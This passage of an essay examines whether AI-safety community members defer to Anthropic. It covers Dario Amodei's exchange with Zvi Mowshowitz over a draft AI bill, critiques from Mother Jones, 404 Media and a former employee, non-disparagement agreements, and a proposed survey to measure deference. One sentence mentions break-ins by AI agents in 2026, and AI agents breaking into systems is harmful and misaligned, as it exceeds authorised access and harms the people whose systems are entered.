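He then listed nine of his own decisions that he said had made AI safer to Anthropic's disadvantage. They included supporting California's SB 53, refusing the Pentagon's terms and declining to sell to companies under Chinese control. He also wrote that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but held back general release until June, when it had better safeguards against hacking. He estimated that the delay had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk" of a several-month lead.

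The dates of the Mythos delay are fairly easy to check, but the size of the sacrifice is Amodei's own estimate. The June essay he cited called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Critics were complaining that Anthropic's draft made that power almost unusable, which weakens his case on the bill.

Mowshowitz published most of the exchange on 27 October. He called it "amazingly great" that Amodei had responded directly. He also agreed that the listed decisions had cost Anthropic a lot, though he thought other considerations had forced several of them. He had first used the word "unacceptable" and now called Anthropic "a frustrating company". Personal attention from a chief executive may have softened his tone, as access can soften a reporter's. But he still didn't think the draft bill was clearly better than passing nothing, so the attention doesn't seem to have changed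 his judgement of it.

### What insiders notice

People in this community have some advantages as critics. Piper's sources must have had access to OpenAI's contracts, and Nanda had signed one of Anthropic's himself. Calvin and Bullock knew enough about AI law to spot problems in how judges would decide cases and who could become an evaluator. Mowshowitz published quickly, in part so that Anthropic employees could start asking questions inside the company.

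They also know which standards Anthropic has publicly accepted. In June, Anthropic had said that Congress should override state law only with federal rules at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own proposal. Mowshowitz and Alex Bores, a New York politician whom he quoted, pointed out that the draft overrode state law with rules weaker than that. Their criticism is harder for Anthropic to dismiss than a claim that all AI regulation is useless or all AI companies are dishonest, because it relies on Anthropic's own document.

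Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) criticised the same bill from outside the community. The magazine missed that the government would need a judge's approval, which Calvin considered one of the worst parts. But it raised two points that played little part in the insiders' arguments: the bill would not count AI-powered fraud as a risk, and Anthropic had spent at least $90,000 in California promoting policies that favour data centres. A voter who is more likely to lose money to a scam than to die in a biological attack might think the fraud exclusion matters more than the clauses the insiders argued about.

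### Criticism within shared premises

Some critics would say that none of this shows real independence, because insiders argue about a contract or a clause but accept that a safety-focused lab should be building frontier AI. On this view, Anthropic can apologise, revise the clause and carry on, and look more trustworthy for having listened.

Several of the texts support this. Piper's 2024 reporting covered how OpenAI treated its staff and did not address whether it should build frontier AI. Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic could be both "the best given the alternatives" and inadequate. That is a strict judgement, but it compares Anthropic with other labs rather than with not building frontier AI at all. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, which came out of effective altruism, also kept recommending jobs at Anthropic while EA Forum users complained about the company's commercial and military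 work.

Calvin's list is harder to classify. Amodei says his "race to the top" strategy works far better for a company at the frontier, so someone who agrees with it will see chips and computing deals as something Anthropic has to accept to influence the industry, while someone who rejects it will see those deals as the harm itself. Amodei called them ordinary business, which assumes the premise that Calvin seemed to be questioning. Amodei's argument also makes it hard to count any amount of growth against Anthropic.

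Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* gives Coxon's whole thread in Turkish. He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the risks well but believe they must get there first, because they expect nobody else to act responsibly. He called this an arrogant gamble that no private company should take on everyone's behalf. He wanted the American labs to agree on a slower pace and thought a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary. The same autumn, Transformer ran a headline that people who prioritise safety should leave frontier AI companies, and attributed the view to the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio.

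The outsiders did not go further than Coxon on this point. Mother Jones wanted stronger regulation but did not argue that Anthropic should stop building frontier models. Like Merchant, who sees Anthropic's ethical image as marketing, 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* doubted the warnings themselves. Insiders rarely doubt them, so they may be slow to notice when a warning is exaggerated. The 404 Media article dismissed Jack Clark's 2025 essay as "self-serving sci-fi speculation", but the essay was about AI systems behaving unpredictably, and the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 made that part of it seem less speculative.

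### Insiders who stay silent

These cases show that friendships and shared worries don't always make people defer to Anthropic. They can't show how common deference is, because critics are easy to find only if they publish. If five members of the community attack a bill, the number who disliked it but kept quiet could be five or 500.

Secret agreements make the silence even harder to interpret. In 2024 a LessWrong post, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, proposed a public register of former employees who were free to criticise the company. Those still under the agreement could not reveal it, so they could be identified only if everyone else spoke up. A commenter in another discussion, *OpenAI Fallout*, noted that OpenAI could have released only some former employees without anyone being able to tell.

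The same problem affected Anthropic. An employee said on the forum that they had found no secret term in their own contract. Another user replied that employees might not see such a term until they received their exit papers. Anthropic has since told people they may disclose these agreements, but McCandlish said the company would still honour its own obligations, for example under mutual agreements. Many people who never signed anything may keep quiet because they want a job at Anthropic, dislike public arguments or think the company is right.

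An anonymous survey could reach some of these people. Researchers could show participants a little-known policy proposal, tell a random half that it came from Anthropic and the rest that it came from OpenAI, and ask how well it protects the public. If people with friends at Anthropic rated the proposal higher under Anthropic's name, and equally worried people without such friends did not, that would be good evidence of deference. The survey should include long-serving employees as well as outsiders. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and owned none of its shares, while colleagues who have been there for years have seen more of the company and have much more money at stake.
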